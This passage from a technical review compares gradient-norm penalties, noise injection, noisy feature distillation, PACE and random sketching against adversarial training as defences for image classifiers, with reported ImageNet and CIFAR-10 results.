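| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
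| Three-step adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalised model had 92% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy, although it never trained on adversarial examples. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by between six and seven points. At 1/255 and 2/255, the two models' robust accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better there, since their baseline trained only at 4/255.

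They also raised the budget to 32/255, using 100-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken too long. The gap between the two models widened with the budget but stayed below 10 percentage points. The penalised model kept at least about 10% accuracy up to 12/255, while random guessing among a thousand classes gives 0.1%. Both models then approached zero. These figures probably overstate both models' robustness, since PGD misses some adversarial examples. At 4/255, the penalised model had 54% accuracy under PGD, about two and a half points more than under AutoAttack.

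Several checks make it unlikely that the penalty only caused gradient masking. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by 0.02%, and adding the suite's optional extra attacks raised it by 0.08%. Adversarial images made with the adversarially trained model's gradients were less effective against the penalised model than those made with its own, and it classified 63.59% of them correctly. If the penalised model's own gradients had been misleading, another model's gradients might have produced stronger attacks.

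### Training cost

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count the forward and backward passes in each training step: two for ordinary training, five for the gradient penalty, and eight for three-step adversarial training. The penalty should therefore take 62.5% as long as adversarial training, and the measured figure was 62.8%.

The penalty saves less computation over adversarial training with two attack steps, which by the same count takes six passes, only one more than the penalty. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used two-step attacks and started from strong pretrained models. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists one of the resulting models, a ConvNeXt-B with a modified input stage, at 56.14% robust accuracy, almost the same as the three-step Swin-B. The architectures and training schedules differ, so this is not a direct test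 of two steps against three.

Single-step adversarial training takes only four passes, but the Swin-B's robustness collapsed partway through training with FGSM and random starting points. At epoch 57, the model had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. Even just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised model, which did not collapse during training.

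### Smooth activation functions

Earlier gradient penalties had not come this close to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function, which each unit applies to its input s. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0. Most modern vision transformers use GeLU, which multiplies s by the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, so its slope changes gradually. SiLU multiplies s by 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its slope also changes gradually.

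Double backpropagation through the penalty uses the second derivative of the activation function. For a ReLU, that derivative is zero everywhere except at an input of zero, where it is undefined.

Suppose a single unit has output a(s), where s = wx + b, w = 2 and s = 0.1. The slope of its output with respect to x is w·a′(s). With a ReLU, the slope is 2. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is 0, so gradient descent on the slope would not change b. With GeLU, the slope is 1.16 and its derivative with respect to b is 1.58. Lowering b by 0.2 should therefore reduce the slope by about 0.32, and it does fall to 0.84.

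A ReLU network can still reduce its input gradient by shrinking weights or by changing its confidence. But the computed update leaves out the effect of units switching on or off, so a step that should lower the penalty may raise it. Adversarial training avoids this problem because PGD needs only first derivatives and the weight update treats the attacked image as a fixed input.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this explanation on a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLU. They made copies that used GeLU or SiLU instead. Replacing ReLU reduced accuracy to zero, so they trained the copies for three epochs to recover it and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each defence and evaluated them using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

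| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy, so the optimisation had failed at this penalty strength. A weaker penalty might have worked better, since gradient penalties had already made ReLU networks more robust on CIFAR-10. Finlay and Oberman's finite difference may also suit ReLU networks better, because it accounts for units that switch on or off between the two points it compares.

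Smoothness also affects how far from the training image the protection extends. If the activation's slope can jump, a small gradient at the image is weak evidence of a small gradient nearby. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes continuously, although it can still change quickly.

Even with smooth activations, training failed if the learning rate was too high at the start or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 for a public, ordinarily trained Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with a gradient penalty must therefore shrink the gradient about a hundredfold, and early updates can be very large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that unsuitable optimiser settings may also have weakened the results of earlier studies.

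### Gradients along image edges

In an ordinary Swin-B, the largest gradient entries tend to lie in flat areas of the picture, whereas in robust models they tend to lie along edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this as the correlation, on logarithmic scales, between edge strength and the size of the gradient of the correct class's score. The correlation averaged −0.45 for the ordinary model and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained models.

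To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, they trained a model to produce it without penalising the gradient's size. They built an edge map by applying horizontal and vertical derivative filters to the image and summing the squared results. The training term rewarded high cosine similarity between this map and the input gradient of one class score, chosen at random with likely classes favoured. After 128 epochs, the model had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

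They take this as evidence that a gradient's resemblance to the image directly causes robustness. Two variants of the experiment count against a simple version of that claim. When they aligned the gradient of the loss instead of a class score, the similarity never rose above zero. When they aligned the absolute size of the class gradient, ignoring its sign, the gradient came to resemble the edges, but its sign flipped rapidly between nearby pixels and the model was not robust. Direction alone cannot explain the successful run either, because the first-order rise in loss, ε‖g‖₁, does not depend on which entries of g are large. Edge alignment probably also made the gradient smaller or smoother.

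*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) also controls the gradient's direction. At each of the first three layers of a small convolutional network, the method rewards alignment between the layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. If the two are parallel, a change perpendicular to the features has no first-order effect on the loss. But an attacker can still choose other changes, and the method does not limit the gradient's size.

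Lin and colleagues' evaluation is too weak to support the claim that their method beats adversarial training. They attacked CIFAR-10 images that all the compared models had classified correctly, and repeated each training method five times. Their method kept 74.57% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.62% for adversarial training, but only 19.35% under AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, compared with 28.04%. Their results for AutoAttack, which includes that targeted attack, cannot be right if the settings were the same, because the undefended network scored 86.34% under AutoAttack but 0% under the targeted attack alone. The result under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does favour their method, with 57.25% accuracy compared with 27.9% for adversarial training. They did not test a pretrained model or ImageNet.

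### Comparison with the best ImageNet models

As of May 2026, the highest robust accuracy in Croce and colleagues' table for ImageNet at 4/255 was 59.68%, achieved by a Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B, trained with the MIMIR method. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues have two models in the table, a Swin-B and a Swin-L.

| Model | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
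| Swin-L | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial training | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L | Gradient-norm penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial training | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| Swin-B | Gradient-norm penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% |

The penalised Swin-L is almost six points behind the best model, and the larger architecture did not narrow the gap to adversarial training. But it has the second-highest clean accuracy of the defended models in the table. The first two rows are effectively tied, because they differ by only six of the 5,000 images in RobustBench's standard ImageNet test.

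The table omits the robust models from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which increased both model size and training data. The best accuracy listed may therefore not be the best achieved.

An independent test supports the results for the penalised Swin-B. On 1,000 ImageNet images, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured 79.1% clean accuracy, 55.6% under 100 steps of PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack. Given the sampling error with so few images, these figures are consistent with RobustBench's. The drop of 2.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack is within the range of 2.3 to 6.0 points for ten other robust models in the same test. A model that relied on gradient masking would usually lose much more. The paper also tested an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S with only 50 million parameters, which had about the same robust accuracy (53.6%)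 but four points lower clean accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a small residual network. The penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, and adversarial training gave 69.81% and 42.05%. The adversarial training baseline was weak, so this comparison favors the penalty. RobustBench lists a network of the same type, which Wong and colleagues trained with single-step attacks that need little compute, at 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy. The ImageNet comparison is more informative because its baseline was among the strongest for its size.

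### The remaining gap to adversarial training

The input gradient at the original image does not explain the gap between the two robust Swin-B models. Its average ℓ2 norm over 3,200 validation images was 0.31 in both the penalised model and the adversarially trained one, compared with 28.7 in the ordinary model. Their largest curvature was also nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.75 respectively, compared with around a million in the ordinary model.

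The two models differ more in the region around the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues picked two random perturbations within 4/255 and compared the loss at a point between them with the value a straight line would predict. The average squared error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ for the penalised model and 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one. They also followed the line from each image to its attacked version. The penalised model had the lower loss close to the image, but further along its gradient and curvature grew faster and its loss became higher. They suggest that this model may have overfitted to clean images, so that its loss is flat at those images, where the penalty is applied, and steeper nearby.

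The results at different budgets fit this explanation. The gap in robust accuracy was 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, so it roughly tripled the first time the budget doubled and quadrupled the second time. A curvature term in the loss would quadruple each time. But accuracy does not follow loss exactly, and the baseline was trained at 4/255, which gave it an advantage at that budget.

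Another part of the gap may come from images that the model already misclassifies. The adversarially trained model had large gradients on most of these images, while the penalised model had small gradients on many of them. The penalty applies to every training image, so the model may use some of its capacity to flatten the loss around images it misclassifies, which cannot raise robust accuracy. Nobody has tested how much this adds to the gap.

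A stronger penalty removed only part of the difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the penalised model for 30 more epochs with weights of 0.6 on the loss and 1.4 on the penalty. Robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Adversarial training had produced unusually small gradients in the green colour channel, but doubling the penalty on that channel slightly reduced both robust and clean accuracy.

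Moving the penalty away from the original image had mixed results. Applying it to images with random Gaussian noise for ten more epochs raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Applying the penalty to adversarial images for one epoch, starting from the adversarially trained model, raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%, but generating the attacks required the computation that the penalty was meant to avoid.

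## Random noise in a network's features

Adding random noise during training penalises a network's derivatives without computing them. A training step with noise takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as an ordinary step, while a gradient penalty needs extra passes. The noise can go into the input or a hidden layer's features. Whether it helps against an attacker depends on where it enters and how easily the network can learn to offset it.

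### Noise in the input

The training program adds a noise vector η to the input x, made up of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ². For small noise, the loss has the same quadratic expansion as for an attacker's change δ, with η in place of δ. The linear term g·η averages to zero because each ηᵢ has mean zero. In the quadratic term ½ηᵀHη, the product ηᵢηⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. Noise therefore raises the expected loss by about ½σ²·tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The trace also equals the sum of the curvatures along d perpendicular directions.

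The chain rule splits H into two parts. One is JᵀSJ, where J is the Jacobian of the class scores and S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores. The other contains the second derivatives of the scores, which are zero inside each linear piece of a ReLU network. If the loss is half the squared distance between output and target, S is the identity matrix and the noise adds a penalty of ½σ²‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. In 1995, Christopher Bishop established this link between noise and Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method that adds a penalty on a function's size or its derivatives to the training error.

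With cross-entropy, S depends on the model's confidence. For two classes, it reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. S is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so noise penalizes equally steep scores about 25 times less at 99% confidence than at 50%.

Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, derive a version for cross-entropy that contains the input gradient directly. If the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, some of the second derivatives cancel on average, and the noise adds ½σ²‖g‖₂², which is the double backpropagation penalty with λ = ½σ². For noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, λ is only about 0.0005. An explicit penalty can be much stronger. Matching λ = 0.1 with noise would take σ ≈ 0.45 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most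 of the picture and make the small-noise expansion useless.

### Comparing outputs with and without noise

Instead of averaging the loss over noisy inputs, a training program can ask the network for the same output with and without noise. To first order, the output f changes by Jη. Entry i of that vector is the sum of Jᵢⱼηⱼ over j, and its square averages to σ² times the sum of the Jᵢⱼ². Adding up the entries gives

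E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J‖_F².

Comparing two independently noised copies doubles this value. In the toy model with output wx and w = 10, noise with σ = 0.1 gives an average squared change of 0.1² × 10² = 1, regardless of the label or how well the model fits it. If f is the vector of class scores, the consistency penalty does not weaken on images that the model classifies confidently, where the effect of noise on cross-entropy shrinks. The penalty also requires only a second forward pass and no second derivatives, because noise multiplies the Jacobian from the input side. Hoffman and colleagues estimate the same Jacobian norm with a random vector on the output side, which requires double backpropagation.

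### Noise in a hidden layer

The same calculation works at any layer, but it then involves only part of the network. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, add independent Gaussian noise of variance σₖ² to the features of each layer k. They prove that the expected loss rises by

½ Σₖ σₖ² tr(JₖᵀSJₖ)

plus higher-order terms, where Jₖ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the features of layer k. For squared loss, each term is ½σₖ²‖Jₖ‖_F².

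Jₖ covers only the layers after the noise. The loss's slope with respect to the input also depends on the Jacobian of the earlier layers, which noise at layer k does not penalise, so the loss can stay steep in the input even if the later layers are very smooth. When every layer receives noise, the last layer's weights affect every term of the sum, while the first layer's weights affect only the term for noise at the input. Camuto and colleagues find that the noise regularises layers near the output most heavily. This leaves the early layers least protected against an attacker who changes pixels.

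They tested the formula on networks with six layers of 256 units. Before training, the leading term was larger than the remainder for every network and noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger during the first 100 training steps. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, networks trained with the explicit penalty had similar test losses to networks trained with noise. The formula thus describes the effect of noise on training quite well, but this alone is little evidence about robustness to attacks.

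### Additive and multiplicative noise

Larger features reduce the effect of additive noise on a network's output. Suppose a network computes h = ax and then z = bh. With squared loss, additive noise of variance σ² on h adds a penalty of ½σ²b² to the expected loss. If a = 1 and b = 10, the penalty is 50σ². If a = 100 and b = 0.1, the output is still 10x, so its slope is still 10, but the penalty is 0.005σ², which is 10,000 times smaller. Gradient descent can therefore lower the penalty by rescaling a and b, without making the network any less sensitive to its input.

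ReLU networks allow this rescaling, since multiplying a unit's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. Goodfellow and colleagues saw features grow like this when they applied adversarial changes to hidden layers, though they did not test random noise there. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourages this growth. When the noise is added at the input, the network cannot use this rescaling, because the training data fix the scale of x.

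Multiplicative noise replaces h with h(1 + ξ), where ξ has mean zero and variance σ². As Camuto and colleagues point out, this is the same as adding noise with variance σ²h², so larger features receive proportionally larger noise. The penalty in the example becomes ½σ²b²h² = 50σ²x² for both choices of a and b, so rescaling no longer reduces it.

Closing that route does not control the input gradient, because multiplicative noise penalises the size of each unit's contribution to the output, not its slope. If the first layer computes h = a(x − 0.5), an input of 0.5 gives h = 0 and the noise disappears, but z still changes by ab for each unit of x. A network can also reduce the penalty through redundancy. If 100 identical units each carry a hundredth of the signal, their independent noise mostly cancels, and the penalty falls by a factor of 100 while the slope stays the same. Redundancy also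 works against additive noise, and wide networks have plenty of units to use this way.

### Average and worst-case changes

Because an attacker can choose the direction of a change, the worst change can raise the loss, to first order, by up to √d times as much as a typical random change of the same length. The gap in the curvature term can be even larger. Suppose all the curvature of the loss lies in one direction, with eigenvalue ν. An attacker's change of ℓ2 length r along that direction adds ½νr² to the loss. Gaussian noise of the same typical length has σ² = r²/d and adds ½νr²/d on average, which is smaller by a factor of d, or about 150,000 for a 224×224 colour image.

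Goodfellow and colleagues call noise with zero mean and zero covariance "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples". Such noise often leaves the loss almost unchanged or even lowers it, so the network learns little from the noisy image. They describe adversarial training as a search among noisy inputs for the few that are hard to classify. Besides the random ±ε noise, they tried noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and the network trained with it misclassified 90.4% of FGSM examples, slightly more than the one trained without noise.

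More noise increases the penalty but lowers clean accuracy, which limits how much noise can be added. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports this trade-off for noise in both inputs and feature maps, using PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks adapted to the defence. Adding noise with σ = 0.02 at test time reduced a network to random guessing unless it had also been trained with noise. Raising σ to 0.07 during training made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy. High robustness required noise in every layer.

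Noise can also follow the directions that attackers use. Roth and colleagues replace ½σ²‖g‖₂² with ½gᵀΣg, where Σ is a running estimate of the second moments of real adversarial perturbations and records which pixels tend to change together. In perturbations from FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, only nearby pixels were strongly correlated. However, the structured penalty was over 25% more accurate than penalties without this structure on randomly sampled perturbations with long-range correlations. That gain is weak evidence about an attacker who optimises each image separately. The method also needs adversarial examples during training to estimate Σ.

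### Noise layers with trainable strength

Choosing a noise level by hand for every layer of a deep network is impractical, so some methods learn the levels during training. In ordinary training, gradient descent then tends to shrink the noise toward zero, because noise usually raises the training loss.

In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) add a unit whose value is a random number ε and connect it to the next layer through trainable weights. In their simplest linear model, the noise adds ½σ²w²b² to the average loss, where σ² is the variance of ε, w is the weight from the noise unit and b is the weight of the following layer. Shrinking either weight reduces this penalty. The best solution has w = 0, and as w approaches zero, the penalty's effect on b also falls to zero. Any robustness that remains must come from changes the noise caused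 earlier in training.

The starting strength of the noise determines what happens:

- Very weak noise makes the noise weights wander at random and hardly affects the network.
- Moderate noise makes them shrink steadily, with some gain in robustness.
- Strong noise first drives the loss up sharply, after which the network recovers and settles elsewhere. Robustness to random corruption improves most here, though training takes longer.
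- Still stronger noise prevents the network from learning anything.

Levi and colleagues switch the noise off at test time. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a convolutional network had 91.0% clean accuracy without noise and 89.0% with a strong noise unit at the input. Training directly on noisy images gave at most 84.6%, because the network could not suppress that noise. The main tests measure accuracy on randomly corrupted images. Levi and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, but they call those results preliminary and show them only as curves. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, did better than the noise units under FGSM, while the noise units did better than the standard regularisers under PGD. They did not compare noise units with adversarial training, so these results give no reason to prefer noise units over adversarial training.

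*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) adds noise α·η to each weight or feature of a layer and keeps it on at test time. Here η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights or features, and α is a trainable strength that starts at 0.25. Because the noise scales with the layer, the network can't make it relatively smaller by enlarging the whole layer, but training can still lower α. The default version adds the noise to the weights. In a fully connected layer, this is equivalent to adding output noise that grows with the length of the input vector.

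Rakin and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked it with seven-step PGD at 8/255. With ordinary training, α fell below 0.01 in every layer, and accuracy was 92.11% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. With adversarial training but no noise when generating the attacks, accuracy was 71.00% on clean images and 18.11% under PGD. With noise in both the attack and the weight update, several early layers kept substantial noise, and accuracy was 84.89% on clean images and 45.94% under PGD. Rakin and colleagues report that these last two accuracies are higher than those from adversarial training alone on the same architecture, by 1.1 points on clean images and 6.8 points under attack.

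In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a pretrained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on adversarial examples for 20 epochs with noise in one fully connected layer per block. They also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on 100 of the 1,000 classes. They attacked each network using ten-step PGD with five restarts, at the same budget as in training. For the noisy networks, they ran PGD both with a single noise sample per step and with gradients averaged over several samples.

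| Network and budget | Clean, no noise | PGD, no noise | Clean, with noise | PGD, one sample | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, fine-tuned, 2/255 | 71.61% | 42.33% | 73.50% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, fine-tuned, 4/255 | 65.04% | 27.24% | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch, 2/255 | 82.90% | 65.44% | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch, 4/255 | 78.12% | 50.94% | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

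Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add between 2.5 and 10 points of robust accuracy. Once the attack averages out the randomness, the noisy networks are less robust than the same networks trained without noise. Popovic and colleagues tried 16 combinations of network, noise placement and budget, some with noise in the features instead of the weights, with the same result each time. With noise in the features, for example, the ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 was 55.12% under ordinary PGD and 42.64% under the averaged attack.

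The noise also raised clean accuracy in all 16 cases. Training against a weaker attack usually produces the same combination of higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The noise probably disturbed the gradients used to make the training examples, so the networks learned from easier ones. This would also explain why the noisy networks' robust accuracy ended up below the baseline instead of level with it.

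### Noisy feature distillation

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) studies attacks on models that companies adapt from public pretrained networks. The attacker knows the public model's architecture and weights but has no access to the adapted model and doesn't know its task. The attacker uses 40 steps of PGD to change an image so that one chosen feature in the public model's second-to-last layer becomes very large. If the adapted model still computes similar features, the changed image often misleads it. The perturbation budget was 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (102/255), almost 13 times the usual 8/255.

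The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. The tests cover five small datasets of dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. On a ResNet-18, the success rate averaged 92% when only the last layer was retrained and 56% after full fine-tuning. The attack succeeded most often against models whose weights or features stayed closest to those of the pretrained network.

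Their defence, noisy feature distillation, trains a new network from random weights on the new dataset. The distillation is an extra training term that pulls the new network's features towards the pretrained network's on each training image. Spatial dropout and weight averaging keep this match loose. Spatial dropout sets a random 10% of the feature channels to zero at each training step, which is a form of multiplicative noise with about the same variance as Gaussian noise of σ = 0.33. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the average of snapshots taken every 500 training steps. The network uses no noise at test time.

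Across four architectures, the average attack success rate fell from 50.75–74.27% to 4.38–6.87%. The baseline was DELTA, which fine-tunes the pretrained weights while also matching the pretrained features. On the ResNet-18, DELTA was easier to attack than plain fine-tuning, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gain over common practice. Averaging the ResNet-18 results over the five datasets shows the effect of each part of the method.

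| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DELTA, from pretrained weights | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Feature matching from random weights | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| The same with dropout | 81.9% | 14.2% |
| The same with weight averaging | 82.0% | 12.0% |
| The same with both (noisy feature distillation) | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Training from random weights, no feature matching | 67.9% | 5.5% |

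Discarding the pretrained weights accounts for 42 of the 67 points between DELTA and the full method. Dropout alone removes another 18 points, so the noise also contributes. But both dropout and weight averaging increased the distance between the two networks' features, which offers a simpler explanation than a flatter loss surface. Networks trained from scratch without noise resisted the attack just as well, even though such networks are normally very easy to fool with attacks that use their own gradients.

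The success rates therefore measure how well an attack transfers from the public model. An attack on the adapted model itself would be much stronger, but Chin and colleagues did not run one. When they tested DELTA plus three-step adversarial training for comparison, attacks succeeded 55% of the time on average. They acknowledge that their own method had an advantage because it uses the knowledge that the attack comes from the pretrained network. Adversarial training, by contrast, is meant to protect against attackers who can see the model they are attacking.

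The method is useful because it keeps most of the accuracy of transfer learning while defending the model against this one kind of attacker. It takes 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. It also lost about six points of clean accuracy on the dog dataset, whose images all come from ImageNet. With only a third of the training images, the accuracy gap to DELTA widened on most of the datasets.

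### PACE

Ni, Zhang and Koniusz (2024), in *PACE*, combine multiplicative noise with a consistency penalty while fine-tuning a pretrained transformer through adapters. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen layer, such as LoRA's product of two thin matrices. If the frozen layer outputs h₀ and the adapter outputs Δh, the noisy layer outputs

h₀ + z·Δh,

where z multiplies each feature of Δh by an independent Gaussian number with mean 1 and variance σ². The program runs each image through the network twice with different noise. It then adds λ‖f₁ − f₂‖² to the classification loss, where f₁ and f₂ are the two outputs. After training, the program removes the noise and merges the adapter into the frozen weights, so the finished model costs no more to run.

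Their theorem treats the noise as multiplying the adapter's weights, which is nearly the same operation. Let Δθⱼ be an adapter weight, ∇ⱼ the derivative of a single output f with respect to that weight, and Mⱼₖ the second derivatives of f with respect to pairs of weights. If the adapter weights are small,

E[(f₁ − f₂)²] ≈ 2σ² Σⱼ Δθⱼ²∇ⱼ² + σ⁴ Σⱼₖ Δθⱼ²Δθₖ²Mⱼₖ².

The first sum follows from the calculation for two noisy copies, since the difference between two independent noise values has variance 2σ². PACE therefore penalises weight gradients, each scaled by the size of its adapter weight. In another theorem, Ni and colleagues show that a smaller weight gradient lowers an upper bound on the expected loss, which links the penalty to generalisation, or performance on new data. They also show that reducing the two sums keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs close to those of the pretrained model.

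None of this limits the input gradient. In the earlier example of a layer with weight 100 and input 0.01, if 99 of the weight is pretrained and the adapter adds 1, the first sum contributes only 2σ² × 1² × 0.01² = 0.0002σ². Almost all of the slope with respect to the input comes from the frozen weight, which the noise doesn't affect.

On VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, PACE raised the average accuracy of a strong adapter baseline from 76.4% to 79.0%. It also improved LoRA on text classification and school-level mathematics problems. Measurements on two image datasets confirmed that weight gradients were smaller and outputs were closer to those of the pretrained model.

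Ni and colleagues compared variants of the method on the CIFAR-100 task, using the same pretrained transformer. The baseline scored 74.9%, multiplicative noise without the consistency penalty 77.4%, and the full method 79.0%. Replacing multiplicative noise with additive noise reduced the score to 75.7%. This fits the argument that networks can make additive noise ineffective by rescaling their features, although the researchers did not measure feature sizes. Applying the noise to the whole layer's output instead of the adapter's gave 75.9%, so the advantage also depends on leaving the pretrained features undisturbed.

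Ni and colleagues' main experiments do not include adversarial attacks. The closest test used ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 16.3%. The A stands for "adversarial", but the dataset contains unmodified photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. PACE could make one kind of attack easier because it keeps the model close to a public pretrained network. In Chin and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded more often on models that were closer to the pretrained network.

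## Random sketching of features and gradients

Sketching compresses the numbers inside a network, whereas feature noise changes their values but keeps all of them. A sketch multiplies a vector v of d numbers by a random k × d matrix S, with k < d, to produce a vector Sv of only k numbers. Programmers mostly use sketches to save memory, computing time or communication, but some researchers have also proposed them as a defence against adversarial examples. Compression alone does not make a loss less steep. A sketch can make a gradient much shorter or much longer, depending on how the sketch is scaled.

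### Lengths, distances and CountSketch

A Gaussian sketch fills S with independent Gaussian numbers of mean zero and variance 1/k. Each entry of Sv then has mean square ‖v‖₂²/k, so the squared length of Sv is ‖v‖₂² on average. The sketch also preserves inner products on average. The relative error in squared length is typically √(2/k), which is 18% for k = 64 and 7% for k = 400, whatever the original dimension d.

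The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to the distances between many points. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021) uses a version for n points and an error τ below one half. If k is greater than 8 log(n)/τ², a Gaussian sketch changes the squared distance between any two of the points by at most a fraction τ, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(τ²−τ³)k/4). The required k does not depend on d, so sketches work best on very long vectors. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, an error of 40% requires about 550 dimensions and an error of 10% about 8,800. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so the lemma allows no compression at 10% error.

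CountSketch is a faster alternative. It multiplies each entry of v by a random sign and adds the result to one of k totals, chosen at random. Take v = (3, 1, −2, 4), with squared length 30, and k = 2. Suppose 3 and −2 go to the first total unchanged, and 1 and 4 go to the second with the sign of the 1 flipped. The sketch is then (3 − 2, −1 + 4) = (1, 3), with squared length 10. Other signs would give 26, 34 or 50. The four results are equally likely and average 30, so the sketch preserves squared length on average, though an individual result can be far off when k is this small.

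### What sketching does to a gradient's length

A gradient g for d inputs or weights must have d entries, so a program that has sketched it down to k numbers needs to expand it again. Multiplying by the transpose Sᵀ gives SᵀSg, which equals g on average for both kinds of sketch. But each entry also carries random error. With a Gaussian sketch, entry i has variance (‖g‖₂² + gᵢ²)/k, and these variances add up to (d + 1)‖g‖₂²/k. The expected squared length of SᵀSg is therefore

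(1 + (d + 1)/k) · ‖g‖₂².

An orthogonal projection P onto a random k-dimensional subspace has the opposite effect. It deletes the part of g outside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can never lengthen g. Because all directions are equally likely, it keeps k/d of the squared length on average. The table compares these operations for d = 512 and k = 64.

| Operation | Average result | Average squared length, relative to g |
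|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sketch and expansion, SᵀSg | g | 9.0 |
| Orthogonal projection, Pg | g/8 | 0.125 |
| Projection scaled up to match g on average, 8Pg | g | 8.0 |

The first and third operations keep only 64 random directions and return g on average, but their outputs are almost three times as long as g. The operation in the second row shrinks g because it leaves out the factor of 8.

For a per-pixel budget, the gradient's ℓ1 norm matters, and a sketch can raise it by spreading the gradient over more entries. If the gradient g has a single nonzero entry of size 1, its ℓ1 norm rises from 1 to about 6 after the projection, and to about 52 after a Gaussian sketch and expansion. If g has the same ℓ2 norm but is spread evenly over all 512 entries, the projection lowers its ℓ1 norm from 22.6 to about 6.

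How a sketch affects an attacker depends on whether it stays in the network after training. Suppose a layer computes W·SᵀS·x instead of Wx. If the sketch stays in place at test time, the gradient that reaches x is SᵀS times the one that W alone would pass back, and the sketch's scaling determines how steep the loss is. Training can undo a favourable scaling by enlarging later weights to restore the weakened signal. If the programmer removes the sketch after training, the attacker faces an ordinary layer with weights W, and the sketch matters only through its effect on the learned weights.

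### Random projections as a defence

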